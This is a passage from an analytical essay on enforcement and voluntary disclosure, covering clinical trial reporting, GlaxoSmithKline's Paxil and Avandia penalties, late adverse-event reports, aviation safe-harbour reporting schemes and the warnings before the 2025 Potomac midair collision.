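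However, these figures do not show that companies are honest, because DeVito and colleagues counted missing results, and a count cannot show whether those results were unfavourable. A company that posts results for 19 of its 20 trials has an excellent record, but if the twentieth found a dangerous side effect, withholding that result does more harm than a university's failure to post a dozen minor studies. A $15,107 fine is also least likely to work on that company, because withholding the result could protect millions of dollars in sales.

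Universities might respond more to a threat to their research funding than to a fine. UAEM notes that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much American medical research and runs the register, can withhold grants from those who have not reported earlier trials. Losing NIH grants would hurt a researcher who depends on them more than the FDA's first fine would, and the NIH already knows which trials it funded.

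### Public tracking in America and Europe

DeVito and colleagues proposed that outsiders publicly audit each sponsor until regulators enforced the law. Their institute at Oxford, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, does this on its website *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials, ranks sponsors and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. The institute was still updating the site in November 2026.

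Publicity about violations can deter companies in other industries, but it may have less effect here. Patients rarely know who sponsored the trials of their medicine, and their doctors are unlikely to prescribe a different one because a company posted its results late. Rankings probably have more effect on a university that wants to be seen as trustworthy, or on a manager who can use a bad score to argue for more staff. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a similar tool that some university medical centres now have. It scores them on seven practices, including whether they post summary results in the European Union's register, as the law requires.

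The Oxford group found a similar failure to post results on the European register before it studied the American law, according to InSight+, an Australian medical magazine. Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, says that simple reminders from medicines regulators have repeatedly raised reporting rates across Europe. Bruckner has campaigned for such reminders, but his claim fits the quick replies to the FDA's pre-notices.

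Even so, late posting remains common in Europe. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, November 2026) reported that only 48% of results were posted within the legal time, not far above the 41% that DeVito and colleagues had found in the United States. The two figures come from different years and rules, so they do not show which system works better. They do suggest that a sponsor who expects nothing worse than a reminder may post results when it arrives, but has little reason to post them earlier. The European Medicines Agency, which oversees medicines for the EU, is introducing new enforcement measures.

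## GlaxoSmithKline's withheld drug safety data

The FDA has apparently never fined a sponsor for leaving trial results off the public register, but drug companies have paid large sums for other offences. In 2012 the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to pay $3 billion, then the largest payment by any drug company. Two of the offences concerned honesty about evidence. GSK left studies of its diabetes drug Avandia out of its reports to the FDA, and prosecutors alleged that it helped to publish a misleading account of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in adolescents. The criminal fines for Avandia and Paxil were about $400 million. Most of the rest of the $3 billion was for illegal marketing.

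### New York's lawsuit over Paxil

GSK ran five trials of Paxil in children and adolescents to qualify for a six-month patent extension that Congress offered to companies for testing their medicines on children. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had published only one of the trials. According to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*, Spitzer alleged that the withheld data showed Paxil worked no better than a placebo in young patients and in some cases was more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. He also cited a 1998 internal memo about managing the release of the data "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". The memo allegedly recommended a full article on only one trial, which had favourable results. That article later appeared in a leading journal of child psychiatry.

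GSK replied that the memo did not reflect its position. In PBS NewsHour's *Paxil Maker Sued for Withholding Negative Studies of Drug* (2004), a spokeswoman said the FDA had received all the studies and GSK had also described them at medical meetings, in journals and in letters to doctors. If the FDA did receive them all, GSK misled doctors rather than the American regulator. Doctors could prescribe Paxil to children even though the FDA had approved it only for adults, and they wrote more than two million such prescriptions in 2002.

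British authorities investigated whether GSK had been slow to tell the country's medicines regulator about the risks to under-18s. Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research* reported that prosecutors dropped the case because the laws in force at the time were too weak to give a realistic prospect of conviction.

GSK settled with New York within three months. It paid $2.5 million, less than 5% of what Spitzer said it had earned from young Paxil patients in 2002 alone. It called the charges "unfounded" and said it settled to avoid a long lawsuit, according to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline Settles Paxil-Related Suit*. But it agreed to publish summaries of all its trials since December 2000, on every drug, along with older trials that mattered medically. No large drug company had agreed to this before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug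 Studies*. GSK had announced a similar plan in June, after Spitzer sued, but the settlement added a timetable.

### How the published trials raised doubts about Avandia

GSK started with Avandia, a diabetes drug. Thirty employees spent a month preparing the results of 65 trials, which the company began posting in September 2004. GSK released them because of Spitzer's lawsuit over an antidepressant, although he had not accused the company of misrepresenting Avandia.

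In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials of Avandia (rosiglitazone) in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*. They chose trials that lasted more than 24 weeks, had a comparison group and recorded heart attacks and deaths from heart disease. MDedge reported that 35 of the 42 came from GSK's website, and that 26 of those had never appeared in a journal.

Patients on Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack than patients in the comparison groups. Kazi (2007), in *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 98% higher, so the result was only just statistically significant. The odds of death from heart disease were 64% higher, but that interval ran from 2% lower to 174% higher. GSK strongly disagreed with the conclusions and said the evidence was incomplete.

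The FDA's later findings partly supported GSK. The agency added a warning about heart attacks to Avandia in November 2007 and severely restricted the drug in 2010, when European regulators recommended taking it off the market. In 2013 the FDA lifted its restrictions after concluding that Avandia did not raise the risk to the heart. The 2007 analysis was still a reasonable warning on the evidence available, but the case shows why a company might hesitate to publish everything. A company that discloses its data honestly can lose a product over a safety concern that the regulator may take years to recognise as mistaken.

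### The studies missing from GSK's reports to the FDA

Three months after the analysis appeared, FDA inspectors began examining how GSK reported on its approved medicines. GSK called the inspection routine, but Fierce Pharma's *GSK rebuked for missing Avandia reports* linked it to the safety concerns. The FDA discovered the missing studies only during the inspection, although some of the reports dated back to 2001.

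Richwine reports in *U.S. FDA says Glaxo failed to report Avandia data* that the FDA's warning letter of March 2008 listed nine studies that GSK had not disclosed to the agency until September 2007, during an FDA inspection. GSK had left another 11 studies out of its annual reports but had given the FDA that information in other ways. By then, GSK had been posting Avandia trials on its website for three years. The FDA could have compared the website with the annual reports, much as two NHTSA employees compared lists of Honda's claims. However, some of the missing studies may not have been on the website either.

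GSK said the omissions were "inadvertent" and that they raised no new safety concerns. In Vivo Blog (2008) pointed out that the FDA did not dispute that they were mistakes. The FDA complained that GSK "lacked appropriate knowledge" of its own Avandia studies and that the company's reports on other drugs might have similar gaps. According to GlaxoSmithKline (2008), inspectors also reviewed how the company reported individual patients' side effects and found nothing to cite.

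This looks more like neglect, as with Honda's date boxes, than a plan to hide a danger. But the missing information included data from two studies that GSK had carried out because European regulators were worried about Avandia's effects on the heart. A company might be expected to keep careful track of such studies, so neglect is a less convincing explanation for that omission.

### What GSK admitted in 2012

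Federal prosecutors in Colorado had begun investigating GSK's sales practices in 2004, and prosecutors in Massachusetts later took over. The Justice Department ran two other investigations, one into Avandia and one into the prices GSK reported to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Whistleblowers had also filed four lawsuits over GSK's marketing, under a law that gives them a share of any money the government recovers.

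Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* sets out the terms, and Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) divides the criminal fine by drug:

| Conduct | Amount | How GSK resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading labelling of Paxil for under-18s | $159.8 million | Guilty plea |
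| Promoting the antidepressant Wellbutrin for unapproved uses | $554.4 million | Guilty plea |
| Forfeiture for Paxil and Wellbutrin together | $43.2 million | Guilty plea |
| Leaving Avandia data out of reports to the FDA | $242.6 million | Guilty plea |
| Misleading doctors about Avandia's safety | $657 million | Settled without admission |
| Promoting drugs for unapproved uses and paying kickbacks to doctors | $1,043 million | Settled without admission |
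| Reporting false prices to Medicaid | $300 million | Settled without admission |
| Total | $3,000 million | |

The three guilty pleas were to misdemeanours. GSK, quoted by MedCity News, admitted only that its periodic reports on Avandia had left out information about the start or status of certain studies. It did not admit to hiding a heart risk, and prosecutors accepted that the FDA had received the data in other forms. The larger Avandia payment settled separate allegations that GSK had claimed cholesterol benefits without good studies to support them, and had sponsored programmes that suggested the drug helped the heart despite the warnings on its label.

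GSK admitted that Paxil's labelling was false and misleading about the drug's use in under-18s. The charge rested partly on the journal article about Study 329. Prosecutors alleged that GSK had helped to prepare, publish and distribute the article, which reported that Paxil worked in young patients although the trial had failed to show this. They also alleged that GSK had held back results from two other trials in which Paxil failed. GSK described its plea more narrowly, as covering "certain aspects of the marketing of Paxil for pediatric use".

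GSK had already made three earlier settlements when it announced the outline of this deal, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK’s Deal With DoJ Is Fourth In Eight Years* (2011). Delery, in *Acting Assistant Attorney General for the Civil Division Stuart F. Delery Speaks*, acknowledged the complaint that drug companies treated such payments as "the cost of doing business". The new terms therefore put some pressure on individuals. GSK could take back up to three years of bonuses from executives involved in serious misconduct, and its American president and its board had to certify every year that the company was complying. GSK would owe $20,000 for each day a certificate or report was late.

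### Comparing the penalties with the gain

Avandia's worldwide sales were $1.56 billion in 2007. At that rate, GSK would have sold about $11 billion of the drug over the seven years when it filed incomplete reports. The $243 million fine is about 2% of that estimate, and the two Avandia payments together, $900 million, are about 8%.

These percentages make the penalty look smaller than it was, because many doctors would have prescribed Avandia even if GSK had been honest, and making and selling the drug cost money. The right figure is the extra profit, which is the additional sales from concealment multiplied by GSK's profit on each dollar of sales. To decide whether concealment paid, GSK would compare that profit with the expected penalty.

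Nobody knows how much Avandia GSK would have sold if it had reported everything, so any estimate of what it gained by concealment depends on assumptions. Suppose complete reports would have led the FDA to add its heart warning two years earlier, the warning would have cut sales by 30%, and GSK kept 70 cents of each dollar as profit. GSK would then have gained about $655 million from concealment. The criminal fine alone would not have cancelled that gain even if detection were certain. The full $900 million would have cancelled it, on average, if the chance of detection were above 73%.

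Suppose instead that the missing reports would have changed nothing, because the FDA already had most of the data. GSK would then have gained nothing by withholding them, and any fine would outweigh the gain. For the reports, that seems closer to the truth, since the FDA did not add its warning until November 2007, months after outsiders had raised concerns. GSK probably gained more from what its sales staff told doctors.

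For Paxil, the relevant sales are those to young patients, since Study 329 had little bearing on adults. Spitzer put these sales at $55 million in the United States in 2002. If sales were the same every year, GSK took in about $300 million between April 1998 and August 2003, the period covered by the charge, so the $160 million fine was more than half of the revenue. If half the prescriptions depended on the misleading account, and 80 cents of each dollar was profit, the gain was about $120 million. The fine was larger, but GSK paid it nine years after the conduct ended, and it would have deterred a company only if the company thought its chance of paying was above 75%. The patent extension was not a gain from concealment, because GSK received it for running the trials.

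GSK's costs went beyond the fines. Some of the $1,043 million civil payment also concerned Paxil, though the Justice Department did not say how much. PharmTech reported that GSK had taken a $3.4 billion legal charge connected with Avandia and the Colorado investigation, part of which probably covered the settlement.

### Penalties on other large drug companies

In a 2020 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, the business ethicist Denis Arnold and colleagues compared large drug companies' revenue with the penalties they had paid over 13 years for illegal activities. UNC Charlotte's *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices* reports that 85% of the companies had paid at least one penalty, and that the total exceeded $33 billion. GSK had the most penalties, 27, and paid nearly $9.8 billion. That was less than 2% of its revenue, according to Pain News Network's *GlaxoSmithKline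 Most Heavily Fined Drug Company*, and its illegal activities had lasted more than seven years on average.

Penalties varied widely between companies. Four had none, and another four had only one or two small settlements. Arnold told The Medical Republic, in *Most big pharma firms broke law in last decade*, that the differences reflected the choices of each company's leaders, and that shareholders usually bore the cost while executives did not. But counting penalties does not show whether a company without any was honest or avoided detection.

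The study also provides little evidence about concealed safety data, because most of the penalties were for pricing, unapproved marketing and kickbacks. Public Citizen, a consumer group, classified only 16 of about 470 drug industry violations from 1991 to 2017 as concealing data. Either companies rarely conceal data or they are rarely caught. A company's total revenue is also an even worse measure of its gain from the offence than one drug's sales, because it includes unrelated products.

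*Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025* (Liu, Ross and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison, though only for kickbacks. It identifies 64 federal cases and compares the penalties with American sales of the drugs involved during the years of the alleged offence. The penalties came to 2.2% of those sales. HealthLeaders reports nearly $10.25 billion in penalties and $458.6 billion in sales, from the 46 cases with enough data.

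Liu and colleagues counted the whole penalty when a case also involved other offences, which makes the percentage too high. They also assumed that the kickbacks continued throughout the alleged period, which may make it too low. Even if 2.2% were exact, we would need to know what share of sales came from kickbacks to tell whether they were profitable. If the share was 5% and the company kept 70 cents of each dollar, the gain would be 3.5% of sales, more than the penalty even if the company was certain to be caught. If the share was only 2%, the gain would be 1.4%, and the penalty would be large enough to outweigh it if the chance of paying was above about 64%.

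### Drug companies report deaths later than other harms

Lawsuits and inspections exposed GSK's conduct years after it began. The FDA depends on reports about individual patients for quicker warnings. When a drug company learns of a serious and unexpected side effect, it must tell the agency within 15 days. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million of these reports from 2004 to 2014. About 10% of them, or 160,000, were late, and almost 40,000 of those took more than six months.

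A report was more likely to be late if the patient had died. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, gives the figures:

| Time until the FDA received the report | Reports without a death | Reports of a death |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 90 days | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| More than 90 days | 4% | Almost 6% |
| Total late | About 9% | About 12% |

A company that wanted to protect a drug would have the most reason to delay reports of deaths, so this pattern is consistent with deliberate delay. Careful checking could also produce it, if the facts of a death take longer to confirm. A researcher at Tufts University told BioPharma Dive that speed should not come before accuracy. But the FDA asks companies to pass on what they have heard without judging whether the drug was to blame, and they can send further findings later. Checking might explain a delay of a few weeks,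 but it is a weak explanation for a delay of six months.

The true rate of late reporting may be higher. Companies supply the date they first heard of each case, so a false date can make a late report look on time. They can also avoid the deadline by classifying a case as non-serious. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices. The data also exclude reports that companies never send.

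Rita Redberg, editor of the journal that published the study, said companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. The FDA can impose a severe penalty, withdrawing a drug's approval, if the maker fails to report side effects. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen newsletter, urged it to make an example of a few companies. But withdrawing a useful drug would also harm patients who take it, so companies have little reason to believe the threat. A moderate fine for each late report would be more believable.

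### Medical device makers' late reports

Makers of medical devices have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. Everhart and colleagues studied more than 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from them between September 2019 and December 2022. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, and another 685,000 had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* overstated these findings when it announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline.

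Of the reports that were certainly late, two-thirds took more than six months. Unlike drug companies, device makers were late less often with deaths than with other harms:

| Event | Reports | Certainly late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

This counts against the idea that companies generally hold back their worst news. But among device makers' reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the lowest-risk devices.

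Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. This suggests that a few companies have poor systems or a large backlog and that most can meet the deadline, so the FDA could reduce lateness considerably by inspecting a handful of firms. Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters and further enforcement, and MedTech Dive quoted their concern that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think "late reporting will be tolerated".

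Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers reported late. Before Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021, it had accumulated thousands of reports of harm without telling the FDA, according to an investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. Other late reports may have a more innocent explanation, such as a company searching its old records and sending in what it had missed. That company would look worse in these figures than one that never searched. If a regulator based fines on the number of late reports, it would have to reduce them for companies that clear their own backlogs, or it would give companies a reason not to search their old records.

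## Aviation's protection for people who report their own mistakes

If an airliner descends too low in cloud and narrowly misses a hill, there is no wreckage or injured passenger, and often only the pilots and an air traffic controller know that anything went wrong. Because detection is so unlikely, a fine for silence would have to be enormous to make them report it. Aviation regulators have therefore tried protecting people who report promptly and truthfully from some or all penalties, a kind of rule that lawyers call a safe harbour.

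Most of these reports concern near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Regulators want to hear about them because another crew may make the same mistake and have an accident.

### How the American reporting system works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain (Connell, 2017, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*). United had reported the incident, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association.

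The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, recommended that the FAA set up a system for collecting such reports. The FAA started one in spring 1975 and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, describes this arrangement as weak because people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can discipline them. In April 1976 the FAA and NASA therefore agreed that NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots' licences, would receive the reports. The FAA still pays for the system, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). AOPA reports that legislation specifically names NASA as the recipient.

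The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on a collision discussed below, describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends it to NASA.
2. NASA's experts read it for hazards and alert the people concerned if the danger is urgent.
3. Analysts combine it with any other reports of the same event and remove names and other identifying details. A real airport becomes "Airport ZZZ".
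4. They label it by type of problem and add it to a database that anyone can search.

A report protects its sender in two ways. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the report as evidence in an enforcement case. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it does not impose a penalty such as suspending a licence. According to Dyer in *Aviation Consumer*, this waiver applies only if the person reports within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and not criminal, and the person has not used the waiver in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. If a report describes one, NASA passes it to the authorities with the sender's name on it.

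For most pilots this makes reporting an easy choice. Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will notice and suspend their licence, costing them $20,000 in lost pay. Staying silent has an expected cost of $1,000, while a report takes perhaps half an hour to write. A carmaker that reports a defect still has to pay for the recall, so leniency is likely to work better on pilots than on manufacturers.

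Reports to ASRS grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). But airlines also carried many more passengers by the 1990s, and more staff had heard of the system, so the growth does not show how much the waiver increased reporting. Better evidence comes from places where the protection changed.

### What happened when the protection changed

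The FAA had tried immunity once before. By the late 1960s, it believed that pilots were not reporting near collisions because they feared punishment. In *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the circular that launched a one-year study, the agency promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision. One pilot's report therefore also protected the other crew and the controller, even if the FAA's investigation then found a violation. The promise had no exception for recklessness, so it was much broader than the later waiver under ASRS.

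The FAA extended the policy twice. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that the agency wanted the second extension because it had begun making changes to prevent collisions and wanted to measure their effect with the reporting rules unchanged. This was sensible, because new rules could have altered the number of reports even if pilots had just as many near collisions. The immunity ended on 31 December 1971, but the FAA still asked for reports and promised in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) that its response would be corrective rather than disciplinary.

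It is hard to say how much difference the immunity made. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called reporting under the policy "successful", but none of the agency's four circulars on the subject gives the number of reports before, during or after. The circulars are good evidence of what the FAA believed about pilots' fears, but not of whether it was right. The FAA offered a waiver again in 1975, presumably because it thought the softer promise of 1972 had not been enough.

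In Denmark, the prospect of press coverage seems to have been enough to discourage pilots from reporting their mistakes, even without punishment. A 1997 freedom of information law forced the Danish regulator to reveal the contents of reports it had received. Airlines complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to slides by the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

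In 2001, Denmark's parliament made reporting compulsory, but guaranteed reporters immunity from penalties and kept their reports confidential. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, notes that, unusually, anyone who breaks a report's confidentiality commits an offence. The regulator told a conference of the ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, that flight reports had risen by more than 75% in the review period from August 2001 to July 2003. It also said that air traffic controllers had sent in many reports on a type of event that nobody had reported before.

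The increase is less impressive than it looks. If the regulator measured it from the low level of 1998, the new total was still about 12% below that of 1996. The regulator was also assessing its own reform. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality together, so the figures cannot show which of them persuaded people to report.

Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over an incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 10 December 1998. A Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway, and they stopped in time. A court fined two of the controllers and acquitted the third. On appeal, the judges found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. Reports from Dutch controllers then fell by 50%, according to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, cited by Moxon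 in *Flight International*. The head of the Dutch air traffic service said the service was "still suffering because of it".

| What changed | What happened to reports | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| FAA grants immunity in 1968 and ends it in 1971 | No counts in the FAA's circulars | – |
| Danish regulator has to publish reports, 1997 | Down by half between 1996 and 1998 | The regulator |
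| Danish law makes reporting compulsory, confidential and free of penalties, 2001 | Flight reports up by more than 75% | The regulator |
| Dutch prosecutors charge three controllers over a 1998 incident | Controllers' reports down by half | Eurocontrol, through the trade press |

The Dutch figure is a percentage given without the underlying counts, and Eurocontrol cited the case while arguing against punishing such errors. Accounts also differ on the timing, with SKYbrary dating the fall in reporting to the convictions in 2002 and Moxon's account attributing it to the prosecution as a whole. Still, several Dutch sources describe a fall, and it came even though the prosecuted controllers received no punishment. If fear of the courts caused it, controllers were afraid of becoming suspects, and a lighter sentence would not have reassured them.

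None of these episodes had a comparison group, so each could have had other causes. But they point in the same direction, and the two falls are harder to attribute to other causes than the rise, because neither country had an obvious reason to have half as many incidents within a couple of years.

### Honest reports or trivial ones

A rise in reports is useful only if they contain something the regulator did not know. AOPA acknowledges that pilots file with ASRS sometimes out of concern for safety and sometimes to gain immunity from a penalty. The waiver is most useful to a pilot who suspects that a controller saw the mistake on radar, so it may encourage reports of errors that the FAA could have found anyway. Those reports can still help, because a pilot can explain why the aircraft was at the wrong height, which radar does not show.

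The FAA's separate database of near collisions accepts any report in which the pilot believed there was a near miss, however far apart the aircraft were, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety*. The agency then rates each event for risk. Even with this loose standard, few of the events recorded around Washington's Reagan airport appear trivial. Of the 28 that the FAA rated between 1987 and 2021, it judged three critical, 24 potentially dangerous and one harmless. This is a small sample from one busy airport, and a system with stronger immunity might attract reports of less serious events.

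Repetitive reports may be a bigger problem than trivial ones. According to an FAA notice, an earlier voluntary programme for reporting near misses ended after three years because the Civil Aeronautics Board, another federal agency, thought more statistics would be "merely repetitious of existing data". A thousand reports of the same hazard are little more useful than the first fifty, unless somebody acts because there are so many.

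To find out how much people leave out of their reports, a regulator needs an independent record. The FAA used to rely on controllers and pilots to report when two aircraft came closer than its rules allow, but it then began to detect every such event automatically. Bellamy (2013) reported that the recorded number doubled in 2012, to 4,394, and that the FAA attributed this to better recording rather than more incidents. If so, about half of these events had previously gone unreported. Some may have gone unreported because the people involved didn't notice that the aircraft were too close, so the gap is not a measure of dishonesty.

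A regulator that wants to count dangerous events should therefore use radar where it can. It still needs reports to learn what the people involved saw, misheard or misunderstood, and they are unlikely to say so frankly if they could lose their jobs for it.

### When the reporter is an airline

The FAA also offers leniency to companies through its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that finds it has broken a safety rule can tell the FAA and normally avoid a fine. The violation must be unintentional and the airline must have begun to correct it, according to AviationPros' *What Do You Have to Do to Get Fired?*.

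Southwest Airlines used the programme in March 2007. The FAA required airlines to inspect older Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once the aircraft had made 35,000. On 14 March Southwest discovered that some of its aircraft were overdue for inspection, and the next day it told the FAA inspector who oversaw its maintenance. He encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would let it avoid any penalty, but did not tell it to ground the aircraft. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March.

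The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that Southwest flew the aircraft on 1,451 more flights over eight days after it first notified the FAA. In April 2008, DOT OIG had estimated in testimony to Congress that these flights carried 145,000 passengers. The FAA had also accepted several earlier disclosures from Southwest about the same type of violation, which should have made it doubt that the airline was fixing the cause.

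Some FAA inspectors had been warning the agency's managers for nearly three years before the disclosure, according to the aviation news service AIN (2008). AIN also quoted Congressman James Oberstar, who alleged that at least 117 Southwest aircraft had flown in violation of the rules, 47 of them overdue for fuselage inspections and 70 for rudder control inspections. Oberstar accused the FAA of a "cozy relationship" with airlines. Southwest's chairman and chief executive conceded in a statement to Congress, reported by Defense Daily, that the airline should have shown better judgement than to keep the aircraft flying.

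Southwest reported the problem within a day, so the programme succeeded in getting information out of the company. It failed because the FAA granted leniency without making sure that the aircraft stayed on the ground until Southwest had inspected them. An airline in that position loses very little by being honest, because it pays nothing and keeps earning money from the aircraft.

Pilots have a strong reason not to repeat a dangerous error even if the FAA waives the penalty, because they are on board the aircraft. An airline, by contrast, saves money every day it postpones an inspection, and a fine may be the main thing that offsets the saving. ASRS also limits each person to one waiver in five years, while the FAA let Southwest disclose the same type of violation repeatedly.

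AviationPros defended the programme against critics who called it a "get out of jail free" card, pointing out that disclosure gives no protection from criminal charges and that the FAA eventually imposed sanctions on Southwest. But the FAA did so only after the case had become a scandal, and the sanctions may have given other airlines less reason to trust the programme, since a regulator could accept their disclosure and still punish them a year later. The FAA could have avoided both problems by accepting the disclosure only once Southwest had grounded the aircraft.

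### Where the protection stops

Complete immunity would protect people who deserve a penalty, such as a pilot who flies drunk or deliberately skips a safety check. Others cannot learn much from these violations, and promising to forgive them might encourage more. The penalty for concealment also has to stay, because leniency leads people to report only when they risk punishment for staying silent, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

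The American schemes exclude the worst cases. Many airlines run their own version of ASRS, in which a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials decides whether to accept each report. The committee rejects a report if the person was grossly negligent or broke the rules on purpose, or if the event seems to involve a crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

European law makes a similar distinction. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* requires aviation staff to report certain events and protects them when they do. It is based on a "just culture", which the EU defines as one that does not punish people for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

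Article 16, which British law retains under the heading *Protection of the information source*, removes the protection in two cases. One is wilful misconduct. The other is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", together with a profound failure to take the care that the situation evidently required. The failure must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. Ordinary carelessness is much less serious than this, so a controller who forgets about a towed aircraft in fog would probably keep the protection.

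Somebody has to apply these words after the event, so a controller deciding whether to report cannot be sure that a prosecutor will see a lapse as ordinary. An investigation can be frightening even if it ends without charges. In *Reconciling Criminal Law Enforcement with Just Culture*, van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh describe how Dutch prosecutors try to combine the two. They recall that an audience member at a 2023 safety meeting objected: "Being a suspect is not compatible with Just Culture!" Some Dutch aviation staff were still not convinced 25 years after the Schiphol incident, although the Netherlands has a good reputation in this field.

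The European Commission reviewed the regulation five years after it came into force. It found that people were sending more reports, and more complete ones, but that countries and companies had trouble applying the just culture rules. The regulation both required people to report and protected those who did, so it is unclear whether the protection caused the increase. The same problem affects the Danish figures.

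Concealment is easier to define than recklessness. Anyone can tell whether a pilot reported within ten days, and a pilot who misses the deadline loses the waiver. A regulator that wants people to trust its promises could punish silence and false reports strictly, and judge carelessness only in rare, extreme cases.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, just short of runway 33 at Washington's Reagan airport. All 67 people aboard died. The airliner was about to land, and the helicopter was flying down the river on Route 4, a published route that passed very close to the approach to that runway.

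Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes there for years. The NTSB found them in every civilian reporting system it searched:

| Reporting system | Who reports | Period | Close calls with helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines' voluntary programmes | Pilots | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 |
| FAA's voluntary programme | Controllers | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 |
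| FAA's compulsory reports | Controllers | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS | All aviation staff | 1988 – 2024 | 33 |

Some of these reports may describe the same event. The NTSB concluded that people had reported more than one close call a month on average in the four years before the crash. Several reports described problems that contributed to the crash, such as helicopters flying above their permitted height or one controller handling both helicopters and airliners. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the plane without any warning from controllers, and suggested better separation between landing airliners and helicopters over the river.

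Accounts of the crash also cite a much larger figure, 15,214, which comes from radar rather than reports. It is the number of times between October 2021 and December 2024 that an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these encounters were probably routine, because the pilots could see each other and had agreed to keep apart. Another radar analysis found about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet, so the airline pilots' 18 reports a year could have covered only about a quarter of them. The NTSB pointed out that pilots may not have noticed the other aircraft, or may have had it in sight and thought there was nothing to report.

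The FAA's failure to act was a bigger problem than incomplete reporting, however. The NTSB found that the agency had been told of the danger and had many chances to recognise it. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that the FAA did not explain why it had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the agency refused because it used that word only for hazards on the ground.

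The pattern was easy to miss among so many reports. Airline pilots had filed 16,116 voluntary reports connected with Reagan airport in under five years, and only 85 of them, about one in 190, were about helicopters. One common safety measure is how often cockpit systems order pilots to take evasive action, but the systems do not give these orders below about 900 feet, and the two aircraft collided at 278 feet. The airport looked fairly safe by this measure because its rate was below the national average. NHTSA's staff made a similar mistake when they judged GM's airbags by the rate of complaints.

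An FAA computer program that searched radar data for risky encounters flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period.

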